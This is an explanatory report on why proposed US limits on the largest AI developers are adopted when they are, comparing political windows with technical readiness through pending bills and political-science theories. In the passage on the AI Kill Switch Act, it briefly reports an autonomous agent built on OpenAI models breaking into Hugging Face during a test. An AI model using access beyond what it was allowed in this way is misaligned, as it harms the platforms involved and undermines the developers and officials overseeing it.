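# Political windows, technical readiness and the timing of limits on the largest AI developers

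## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Lawmakers have proposed many legal limits on these companies but adopted few. People usually explain this gap in one of two ways. Some say limits are adopted when political power shifts, so that a stalled bill passes after an opponent loses an election or drops an objection. Others say limits are adopted once the technical tools exist, because nobody can run a rule without specifying which systems it covers, checking whether companies obey it and stopping them when they don't. People who accept the first explanation should work on elections and coalitions, while those who accept the second should fund measurement.

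By early December 2026 the United States had become the obvious place to ask this question. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and several bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) were pending, but Congress had enacted none of them. Commentary circulating that week described both political and technical obstacles. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law. It also quoted Nat Purser, of a research institute that favours mandatory audits, as saying that models become harder to oversee as they get more powerful. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought the bills now had enough substance and that the open question was whether Congress would act.

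### Dominant developers

A dominant developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Draft laws identify these companies by a proxy, usually the computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, or revenue.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). The bill classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in the "very large" category.

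Other bills use different thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, uses computing cost and revenue instead of an operation count. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, combined the 10^26 threshold with a $500 million threshold for the developer's yearly revenue, which is easier to reach than $500 million from a single system.

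A test based on revenue alone would exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains frontier models but has nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* made this complaint about an earlier draft, and the FRONTIER Act addresses it by setting no revenue minimum for its lowest tier. A test based on computation becomes outdated if developers learn to get the same capability from less of it. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the official could not adjust them to cover a dangerous model trained with less computation.

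### Constraints

A constraint is a legally binding duty or prohibition that changes what a developer may do. The accord that the heads of several AI companies signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 provides for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary, so it is not a constraint.

Constraints vary widely in strength. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes proposals at most of the steps below. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* is the source for the state law in the first row, and Hashim and colleagues are the source for the licensing bill.

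| Step | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026 |
| Audit | Let an independent party check its conduct | FRONTIER Act |
| Liability | Answer in court for harm its systems cause | CLAIM Act, a discussion draft |
| Licence | Obtain approval before releasing a model | MONITOR Act |
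| Shutdown order | Stop a system when an official orders it | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Ban | Refrain from releasing a whole class of system | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

The order is rough. A licence that officials grant to everyone would burden a developer less than one large damages award, and a single bill can belong to several steps (the FRONTIER Act requires publication and audits and also allows emergency orders). The steps still matter for the argument because they require such different tools. A regulator can enforce a duty to publish with little more than a list of companies and a calendar, but to enforce a ban on superintelligence, it needs a test that distinguishes a superintelligent system from a very good one. A case about a publication duty is therefore weak evidence about a ban.

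### Political windows

A political window is a limited period in which lawmakers can adopt a measure that someone could previously block. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, but politicians and reporters now use "window" in two senses. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, the Democratic congressman Scott Peters warned, in a statement published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, that the window to get AI policy right was closing and that Congress should act before the technology outran it. He was worried about whether tools and rules would still fit the technology when they arrived. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before the elections was essentially shut. They were referring to the congressional calendar, and only this second use matches Kingdon's sense.

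If the only evidence that a window was open is that a law passed, the claim that laws need open windows cannot be proved wrong. The test is therefore to examine the veto points, the stages at which a person or body can stop a measure, before looking at the result. A window counts as open if the people at those points have been replaced, or if they have changed their position for some reason other than a new tool. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and official attention, can change their position without anyone losing office.

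### Technical readiness

Technical readiness means that regulators can define what a limit targets, measure compliance, and detect and stop breaches. A proposal may do well on one of these and badly on another.

*A definable target.* Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, has proposed that any AI company worth $1 billion or more should need a charter from Congress to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not define "AI company", and many firms worth that much now build or sell something with AI in it. The framework therefore sets a threshold without specifying which companies it applies to, though it is only an outline and a later text could add a definition.

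*Measurable compliance.* Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor can check records to see whether a large developer has followed its own published safety plan. Each very large developer must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether it achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which perhaps nobody can judge yet. The bill defines this as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It gives no method for weighing one against the other. Would-be verifiers must propose their own benchmarks, and the official who licenses them must revoke a licence if new technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete. These clauses suggest that the drafters knew the methods for measuring this were unfinished.

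*Enforceable consequences.* The AI Kill Switch Act looks strong on enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would reach an incident like the one that prompted it, and given that wording, the doubt is reasonable. This is a drafting fault that a committee could quickly fix. Only a problem like the verifier's, which redrafting can't fix, supports the view that the technology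 is holding the law back.

### Four hypotheses

For each case, the dates that matter are when lawmakers adopted the limit and when it began to bind in practice. The hypotheses differ on one or both dates.

If **political power decides** when limits are adopted, they should follow elections, changes of leadership and changes of mind at a veto point, and the state of the technical tools should make little difference. Utah's HB 286 is consistent with this hypothesis. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, much as California's law already did, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).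 The letter had no legal force, and the sequence alone does not prove that it caused the bill to fail. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a coalition that held every veto point and wanted a limit, but shelved it because nobody could define or measure what was to be limited.

If **technical readiness** decides the timing, limits should appear soon after a tool matures, under governments of either party, and opponents should give way once their practical objections are answered. A tool that went unused for many years while the harm continued would be evidence against this explanation, as would a law that passed and worked when no tool was available or expected soon.

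**Both are needed.** Limits that work should appear only where a window is open and a tool is ready. This claim sounds the safest of the four and is the easiest to protect from refutation, because after any failure one can look for a condition that was missing. Both conditions should therefore be judged as they stood before the vote, as with the definition of a window. A limit that took hold with either condition absent would then count against the claim.

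**A political decision creates the readiness.** On this view, the law comes first and the tool follows, because a mandate brings money, customers and a deadline. Such laws are called technology-forcing because they demand a result that existing technology cannot yet deliver. The FRONTIER Act is partly technology-forcing, since it gives officials 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules for verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, delays most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem given the pace of the technology. The hypothesis would be weakened if deadlines passed without a tool being built and were followed by waivers, postponement or repeal. It would also be weakened if engineers had been about to finish the tool anyway.

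Sorting cases by window and by tools gives four cells.

| | Tools ready | Tools not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Window open** | All four hypotheses predict a limit that works. | *Power decides*: lawmakers adopt a limit, whether or not it works. *Readiness decides* and *both are needed*: no working limit. *A decision creates readiness*: adoption first, tools afterwards. |
| **Window shut** | *Readiness decides*: opponents give way and lawmakers adopt a limit. The other three: no limit. | All four hypotheses predict no limit. |

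The top left and bottom right cells provide almost no evidence, since all four views predict the same thing there. Utah's bill belongs at the bottom left, where it counts against *readiness decides* but doesn't help distinguish among the other three. Only cases in the top right cell can do that, and it may take years to tell a technology-forcing rule from an empty one. Cases can also change cells. If models are becoming harder to oversee, as Purser says, a limit that was workable when it was drafted may belong in the right-hand column by the time anyone votes on it.

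### How a bill becomes a US law

Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors must reintroduce it in the 120th, which runs to January 2029. Most bills stall early. LegiScan's tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no action after the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Control of a chamber therefore matters, because the majority chairs the committees and sets the agenda.

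A bill can pass the House with a simple majority, but most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. When a minority withholds those votes, it is called a filibuster. A bill on data centres' electricity costs passed the House 417 to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

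The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Even if every Democrat supported it, a bill would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that new AI bills must survive the veto of an administration that prefers light regulation. The election gave Democrats control of the committees and the agenda, but the filibuster and the president's veto remain, so by the test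 given above, the window in January 2027 is at best half open.

Two routes make it easier for a bill to become law. Sponsors can attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defence authorisation. The president can still veto it, but he loses the rest of the bill as well. The National Law Review expects AI bills without broad Republican support to need this route. Sponsors can also use the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the seating of the new Congress, when the old one still legislates. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes a major environmental permitting law that passed the Senate on 19 November and the House on 1 December, with Trump's strong support and Democratic votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill in the same session, but it was still in committee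 in late November.

Finally, a federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state rules stand, while a ceiling blocks them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the targeted statutes as those of California, New York and Illinois. In November Trahan announced a version with a floor instead, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises a floor for the SAFE AI Act too. Under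 a ceiling, a weak federal statute could leave a dominant developer with fewer duties than before.

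## Theories of when policy changes

### Streams and windows

John Kingdon developed the idea of a political window from more than 240 interviews, mostly with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He wanted to know why officials take up some subjects in a given year and ignore others that are just as serious. He argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three kinds of activity, which he called streams, run side by side in government and seldom affect one another.

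In the problem stream, people come to see a condition they have long put up with as something the government should fix. Focusing events, worsening statistics and complaints about existing programmes can all prompt this, according to the summary in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023). Attention in this stream can shift within days.

The policy stream moves much more slowly. Specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups circulate, criticise and recombine proposals in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup". Most ideas are abandoned, and the survivors are those that other specialists consider technically workable, that are affordable, and that are acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast how slowly solutions develop with how quickly a subject can reach the agenda.

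The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest group campaigns and who holds office. Elections change it on fixed dates, and shifts in the national mood can change it between elections.

In Kingdon's theory, policy entrepreneurs bring the streams together. These are people who put time and reputation into a proposal and look for a problem to attach it to. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that the framework is meant for ambiguous situations, in which people can see the same event as several different problems. For example, Lieu and Moran took OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to give officials a shutdown power, but someone else could have taken it as a reason for a different bill, one regulating how companies run their internal tests.

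Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* draws on Kingdon to explain why policy windows close. Officials may believe they have dealt with the problem, people may give up hope of progress, the crisis may pass, or an important official may leave. A window can also close because nobody can agree on a single proposal, which is why Kingdon thought a worked-out proposal had to exist beforehand. Specialists may need years to refine an idea, but a window may last only months, so anyone who starts drafting when it opens will probably finish too late. Cairney and Zahariadis think most windows close before anyone can use them.

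Kingdon's theory only loosely matches the hypothesis that both conditions are needed. He was mainly explaining how subjects reach the agenda, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a further step, in which officials choose one idea over its competitors. Kingdon's standard of feasibility is also lower than technical readiness, because a proposal meets it if specialists believe the idea would work. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could probably meet it already, although nobody has a settled method for the judgement they would have to make. A law could therefore pass during one of Kingdon's policy windows before the tools it depends on exist.

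### The framework applied to US AI policy

Schiff used Kingdon's framework to study federal AI policy from 2016 to 2020. He took 63 documents, about 2,300 pages in all, that the government had listed as its key AI papers. Most came from executive agencies. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and statistics they mentioned. "Traditional" labels covered economic growth, technical progress and rivalry with other countries, "transformative" labels covered social and ethical harms, and "hybrid" labels covered subjects such as privacy and safety, which officials discussed in both ways.

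Nearly 96% of the focusing events in these documents were traditional, such as technical advances or AI victories at games. Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although newspapers had by then reported wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. Ethics came up in 57 documents but was the leading theme in only 12, while innovation led in 40. More than half of the solutions officials proposed were cooperation (mainly between government and industry), research and adoption, better access to data, or a larger skilled workforce.

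Schiff offers two explanations from Kingdon's framework for why so much talk of ethics led to so few concrete measures. The first is technical feasibility. Privacy and similar problems seemed to have engineering fixes, so officials could propose something specific. A 2019 document from the Commerce Department and its standards institute recorded wide agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but also doubt about whether the science was ready. The second is that some measures went beyond what policymakers would tolerate. Hardly any document proposed redistributive taxes or a stronger safety net in response to AI's effects. Governments have long known how to do both, so technical feasibility can't explain why they were left out.

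The study therefore gives each side of the argument a little support. Schiff did all the labelling himself, and he calls his explanations preliminary. The documents also stop in 2020, before the current generation of AI products, and mostly leave out Congress, where a limit on dominant developers would have to pass.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A well-known weakness of Kingdon's framework is that analysts can use it to explain any outcome, since they can say that the streams met when a law passes and always find a missing stream when one fails. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) says the framework is popular because its concepts are flexible enough to fit most cases, but he also considers this flexibility a flaw. He complains that most scholars apply the framework superficially.

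The reply is that the framework rules some things out, provided the analyst assesses each stream before the vote. It would look wrong if legislatures often adopted proposals that no specialist had discussed before the crisis, or passed major laws when neither the problem nor the politics had changed. The advance check on veto points covers the politics stream, and a dated draft allows a similar check on the policy stream. The FRONTIER Act's text has been public since July 2026, so anyone can judge how finished it was before the November election. This reply seems to justify using the framework to sort cases, but not to forecast, because Kingdon gives no method for calculating when a window will open or how long it will last.

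### Long quiet and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied long runs of decisions instead of single ones. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most fields to a small circle of committee members, officials and lobbyists who see the subject similarly. That circle answers complaints with small adjustments. Large change comes when outsiders persuade people to see the subject differently and political leaders start paying attention. This attracts more attention and new groups, and policy can change a lot in a short time.

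The best-known evidence comes from budgets. Baumgartner and Jones, with James True and other colleagues, divided US federal spending authority since 1947 into categories, adjusted it for inflation and calculated each category's percentage change from year to year. If officials had responded smoothly to a steady flow of independent news, the changes should have formed roughly a bell curve. Instead, most categories hardly changed in most years, moderate changes were scarcer than a bell curve would imply, and very large changes were far more common.

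The pattern is strong evidence that policy moves in jumps, but it can't show what sets off a particular jump. It also comes from budgeting, where changes rarely have to wait for technical tools, since Congress can double a programme's budget by changing a number. On this theory, we can infer very little from several years without a federal law on frontier AI, because a long quiet period can be followed by a burst of legislation or by more quiet.

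### Whose agreement is needed

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change in policy. This is whoever occupies a veto point, in the terms used so far. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as collective players, such as parties, become more united. A British government with a parliamentary majority is the only veto player in its system, whereas an American bill faces several. Because the theory deals with formal powers, it does not easily explain cases like Utah's HB 286, which failed after the White House sent a letter, even though the White House had no vote in the state's legislature.

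Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* identifies which legislator's vote matters in Congress. Its model places legislators on a line according to how much of a policy they want. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* explains that the legislator in the middle of the line first proposes a bill, which must then survive the filibuster and the veto. A bill's supporters have to win over the legislator whose vote completes whichever majority they need.

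Gilson (2023), in *How Game Theory Explains Joe Manchin’s Defense of the Filibuster*, reports an example from Krehbiel. The Senate majority leader wants to spend $10 billion on something that now gets nothing. Senator Joe Manchin wants to spend $4 billion and dislikes a proposal more the further it is from that figure in either direction. He will therefore accept up to just under $8 billion, which is as far from his ideal as zero is. If 51 votes are enough, the leader needs Manchin's vote. If the bill needs 60 votes, the leader must instead win over a moderate Republican by cutting the figure to about $6 billion, which implies that this senator's ideal is about $3 billion. The last row of the table extends the example to a president who would veto the bill, with an invented ideal of $2 billion for the 67th senator.

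| Obstacle | Votes needed | Ideal of the senator to win | Most that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a majority | 51 | $4 billion | Just under $8 billion |
| Filibuster | 60 | About $3 billion | About $6 billion |
| Filibuster and a hostile president | 67 | $2 billion (invented) | Just under $4 billion |

The senator who completes the majority affects both whether a limit passes and how strong it is, on a scale from publication duties up to bans. Supporters of licensing may therefore have to choose between getting audits now and getting licences much later.

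Brady and Volden explain in *Revolving Gridlock* that Congress cannot change a policy that lies between the positions of the senator who can sustain a filibuster and the senator who can sustain a veto. Under a conservative president, this gridlock region runs from the 41st senator to the 67th, counting from the liberal end. An election changes policy only if it shifts the region enough to leave existing law outside it, which is why Krehbiel thinks it matters little whether one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

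The minimum wage shows another way gridlock can end. Under a 1977 law it rose to $3.35 an hour in 1981, and it stayed there because liberals lacked the votes to raise it and conservatives the votes to cut it. An attempt to raise it in 1988 fell seven votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. Inflation kept reducing what $3.35 could buy until even many moderates thought the wage was too low, and the gridlock ended under a Republican president. Something similar could happen with AI if models become more capable while federal law stays the same, since a senator who was content with no rule in 2026 might not be in 2028. That would count as an open window, even if nobody had lost an election or invented a new tool.

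The evidence for Krehbiel's model is mixed. Early tests found little support for its central prediction, that Congress passes fewer laws when the gridlock region is wide. Gray and Jenkins, in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017), separated ideological major laws from non-ideological ones, and then found results consistent with the prediction. The model's fit to AI is therefore uncertain. Magazinnik lists several assumptions that might fail, including a single ideological dimension and the absence of parties and interest groups. The main frontier AI bills have sponsors from both parties, and 99 senators voted together against the moratorium on state laws, so a single left-right dimension may describe positions on AI poorly.

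### Why popular reforms wait

Deadlock can also last when everybody agrees that something must change. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) studies governments with deficits that everyone knows they must close. The deficit causes inflation that hurts two groups, but whichever group gives in first will pay most of the new taxes. Each group knows how much it is suffering but can only guess how much the other is, so each waits for the other to give in. Economists call this a war of attrition, a model they took from biologists studying animals that fight over a prize.

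A group gives in when the expected gain from waiting a little longer has fallen to the cost of waiting:

p × (2α − 1) / r = γ × (θ + ½ − α)

The left side is the gain. Here p is the yearly chance that the rival gives in, and α is the loser's share of the new taxes. The difference between the loser's share and the winner's is 2α − 1, and dividing by the interest rate r turns that yearly difference into a lump sum. On the right side, γ is the part of government spending that harmful taxes such as inflation cover in the meantime, and θ measures how much the group suffers from them. The ½ is added because the group also pays half of those taxes while it waits, and α is subtracted because waiting postpones paying the loser's share. Both sides are in multiples of the yearly tax revenue needed to close the deficit.

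In an invented example, the loser pays 70% of the new taxes, the interest rate is 5%, γ is 0.5 and θ is 0.6. Winning is then worth 0.4 ÷ 0.05, or 8 years of the new taxes, while waiting costs 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 of a year's taxes for each year of delay. Dividing 0.2 by 8 gives 2.5%, so the group will hold out as long as it sees more than a 2.5% chance per year that its rival will give in. If the loser pays only 55%, winning is worth 2 years of taxes, waiting costs 0.275, and the group gives in once the chance drops below about 14%. The chance drops over time because a rival that still hasn't conceded is probably not suffering much. Fairer terms therefore bring an earlier settlement, and with an equal split neither group would gain by waiting.

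The model implies that a deadlock can end without a better proposal. Alesina and Drazen point out that successful plans often look much like earlier failures. Raymond Poincaré's French programme of 1926 resembled his programme of 1924, and many parts of Israel's 1985 plan had already failed to win the government's approval. In Germany, the successful reform of November 1923 followed a law that let the government act by decree. The plans had been available for some time, but the political balance had changed. Alesina and Drazen chose these episodes to motivate their model, so the episodes can't also be used to test it. Economists later tested it with data from many countries.

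They say the argument applies to any policy change that creates clear winners and losers. The dispute over preemption may fit this description. Many people in Congress want a federal AI law but disagree about whether it should let states pass stricter rules, and so about whether states or companies give something up. If this is a war of attrition, it could end with one side accepting a text it had already rejected.

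In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) argue that voters may reject a reform that would benefit most of them because they don't know how it will affect them personally. In an example with 100 voters, 40 work in an industry that will certainly benefit, and each of them gains 0.2. Of the 60 in another industry, 20 will manage to switch and also gain 0.2, while the other 40 will each lose 0.2. The reform would therefore leave 60 voters better off. But the 60 workers in the second industry can't tell beforehand which of them will switch. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, for an average loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote no. They can vote this way without being timid or irrational, even if everybody knows that a majority would come to like the result.

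Voters can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a reform that most of them then regret, but they learn how they have fared and can repeal it. Voters who reject a reform don't learn how they would have fared, so they keep rejecting it, and the errors add up to a bias in favour of existing policy. Fernandez and Rodrik cite South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses that later defended the change. A comment on their article, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that a reform creates some of its own supporters by drawing people into the activities it rewards.

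In this model, technical tools have a political role that they lack in the other models of delay. Trial audits or good estimates of compliance costs could show smaller AI companies, or businesses that buy AI services, whether a limit on the largest developers would help them, and some opponents might then change their minds. Better information could also defeat a limit whose supporters had misjudged their interests. Some of that information may become available only after a government has acted. Legislators in other states might learn more from California's law than from another year of argument.

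### Control early or control late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can still change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies and customers depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

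In the dilemma, readiness increases as political feasibility declines. As a technology spreads, regulators collect incident reports and develop tests, while its makers gain revenue, lobbyists and users who vote. If regulators need five years of experience to write a workable limit, but the companies become too powerful to regulate after three, regulators are never both ready and politically able to act. If those numbers were reversed, they would have two years in which to act.

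AI may not follow this pattern neatly. A bad accident can increase support for control long after an industry has grown rich, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill when OpenAI was already a very large company. Technical readiness might also fall over time. If Purser is right that more powerful models are harder to oversee, waiting could make limits harder to pass and to administer.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this would favour laws that start collecting information early and let officials tighten or loosen the rules. The FRONTIER Act follows part of that advice, since officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them.

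### An illustration: ten months to pass a law

An example with invented numbers illustrates Kingdon's point about preparation. A window stays open for ten months, roughly the time from the first day of the new Congress in January 2027 to early November. Three measures need 3, 12 and 24 months of preparation, and a measure must be ready before the window shuts.

| Preparation needed | Work begins when the window opens | Work begins 12 months earlier | Latest workable start |
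|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Ready in month 3 | Ready 9 months before the opening | Month 7 |
| 12 months | 2 months too late | Ready on the opening day | 2 months before the opening |
| 24 months | 14 months too late | 2 months too late | 14 months before the opening |

Only the three-month measure can wait for the election result. Legislatures also need time for hearings and votes. If that takes four months after preparation ends, the latest possible start date for each measure moves four months earlier. Work on the 24-month measure must then begin a year and a half before the window opens, when nobody can be sure that it will open.

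Starting as early as possible can also be a mistake. Suppose progress in AI makes any design obsolete a year after it is finished. A measure that takes three months to design, begun 12 months before the window opens, is ready nine months early. It is out of date by month 3, but the legislature can't finish with it until month 4. Starting later, or revising the design shortly before the opening, would have been better.

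Congress could also pass the 24-month measure unfinished and order someone to complete it, much as the SAFE AI Act draft would postpone most of its duties for 18 months. Only the drafting and voting would then have to happen within the window. But the tool would still have to be built after the window closes, when a less friendly Congress or administration may be able to postpone or repeal the requirement.

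### What the theories predict for the four hypotheses

The theories make the following predictions for the two situations in which the hypotheses disagree.

| Theory | Window open, tools not ready | Window shut, tools ready | Closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's streams | No limit, unless a credible proposal already exists | No limit; the proposal waits | Both are needed |
| Punctuated equilibrium | A large change is possible, whether or not it works | Small adjustments | Political power decides |
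| Veto players and pivotal votes | A limit as strong as the deciding vote accepts | No limit, unless the tool changes that vote | Political power decides |
| War of attrition | One side gives in, often to an old plan | Deadlock continues | Political power decides |
| Uncertainty about who gains | Leaders may impose a limit that becomes popular | No limit, unless the tool shows voters that they gain | Political power decides, with some support for a decision creating readiness |
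| Collingridge's dilemma | Common early on: control is possible but poorly informed | Common later: knowledge without enough power | Both are needed, and they rarely coincide |

None of these theories supports the view that readiness alone decides the timing. They imply only that a tool can matter by persuading the people who hold the deciding votes. The hypothesis that a political decision creates readiness gets only indirect support, mainly from Fernandez and Rodrik. They describe how people learn their own interests after a reform, which is a separate question from whether engineers will build a missing test because a law requires it.

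The agreement among the theories is less convincing than it looks, because most of them grew out of work on taxes, tariffs, budgets and wages. Governments already knew how to collect a tax or enforce a minimum wage, so a missing tool could seldom have caused delay in the cases these scholars studied. Testing whether a missing tool can delay policy requires looking at limits on technologies that regulators did not yet know how to measure or control.

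## Statistical studies of reform timing

Economists and political scientists have tested several of these theories on large sets of countries and laws. Most of the cross-country work studies stabilisations, in which a government greatly reduces its budget deficit or inflation, and liberalisations, in which it removes controls on trade, banks or other markets. Neither closely resembles a limit on AI developers, and liberalisation is nearly the opposite of one. But governments have done both often enough for researchers to look for patterns, while there are still too few AI laws to analyse this way.

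### Which governments act in a crisis

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, set out to test the war-of-attrition model, in which each group delays a reform in the hope that the other will pay for it. They used yearly data from rich and developing countries for 1960 to 2003. A country counted as being in crisis if its deficit or its inflation was in the top quarter of all the values in the data. For deficits that meant at least 4.75% of gross domestic product (GDP), and for inflation at least 14.05% a year. They then measured how far the deficit or inflation fell over the next one to four years, using this equation:

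change = β₁ × politics + β₂ × crisis + β₃ × (crisis × politics) + country and year effects

"Crisis" is 1 in a crisis year and 0 in any other. "Politics" is a feature of the government, such as a ruling-party majority in the legislature. β₂ is the extra change after a crisis in a country without that feature, and β₃ is the further change in a country with it. The country effects remove lasting differences between countries, and the year effects remove shocks that affect all countries in the same year.

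The paper describes stabilisations as "more likely" under some governments than others, but its regressions estimate how far the deficit and inflation fell, not the probability of a reform. The table uses the regression coefficients to show how much further each fell in the year after a crisis year than in the year after an ordinary one.

| Type of government | Extra fall in the deficit (points of GDP) | Extra fall in inflation (percentage points) |
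|---|---|---|
| Directly elected president | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| No directly elected president | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Ruling party has a majority in the legislature | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| Ruling party has no majority | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Fewest checks on the executive | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Most checks on the executive | 1.4 | 6.5 |

All the gaps between paired rows are statistically significant except the last one for inflation, which could easily be chance. The gaps in the deficit column also change with time. Four years after a crisis, presidential systems led by 1.3 points instead of 1.9. By the third year, majority governments no longer responded more strongly to crises than other governments did, but they were cutting deficits further whether or not there had been a crisis.

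The party in power seems to have mattered less than how much power it had. Alesina and colleagues found that left-wing governments reacted to crises much as other governments did. Left-wing governments cut deficits somewhat more in general, but this result was weaker under a different specification. This qualifies the hypothesis that political power decides the timing of reform, since replacing one party with another may do little unless the new one can overcome the veto points.

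The United States is hard to place in the table because it has both a separately elected president, which goes with faster adjustment in these data, and strong checks on the executive, which go with slower adjustment. The authors avoided calling faster governments better, since a government that can overrule its opponents may stabilise sooner by making them pay most of the cost.

#### How far to trust the estimates

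The paper warns repeatedly about reverse causality, meaning that the supposed effect may be producing the supposed cause. It raises this mainly about loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which countries seek because they are in trouble. It finds at best weak evidence that IMF programmes reduce deficits. The crisis variable has a related problem. A country without a large deficit has nothing to stabilise, so researchers can't observe whether it would have stabilised in calmer times.

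The regression can also count the end of a temporary rise in the deficit as reform. Suppose a government usually runs a deficit of 3% of GDP, and one year it spends another 4% on rescuing a bank. Its deficit rises to 7% and returns to 3% the following year. The regression counts this as a crisis followed by a four-point fall, although the government reformed nothing. Such spikes probably account for some of the general crisis effect. The differences between types of government are harder to explain this way, because temporary spikes should fade under any constitution, but they could still mislead if spikes are shorter in presidential systems. The authors checked that the results did not depend on Latin America, where many such systems and many inflation crises occurred.

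### The crisis hypothesis

The crisis hypothesis holds that crises bring about reform. In the war-of-attrition model, a crisis makes waiting more painful, so one side gives in sooner. Kingdon's focusing events work differently, by drawing attention to a problem, but people who expect an AI disaster to produce an AI law are making much the same prediction.

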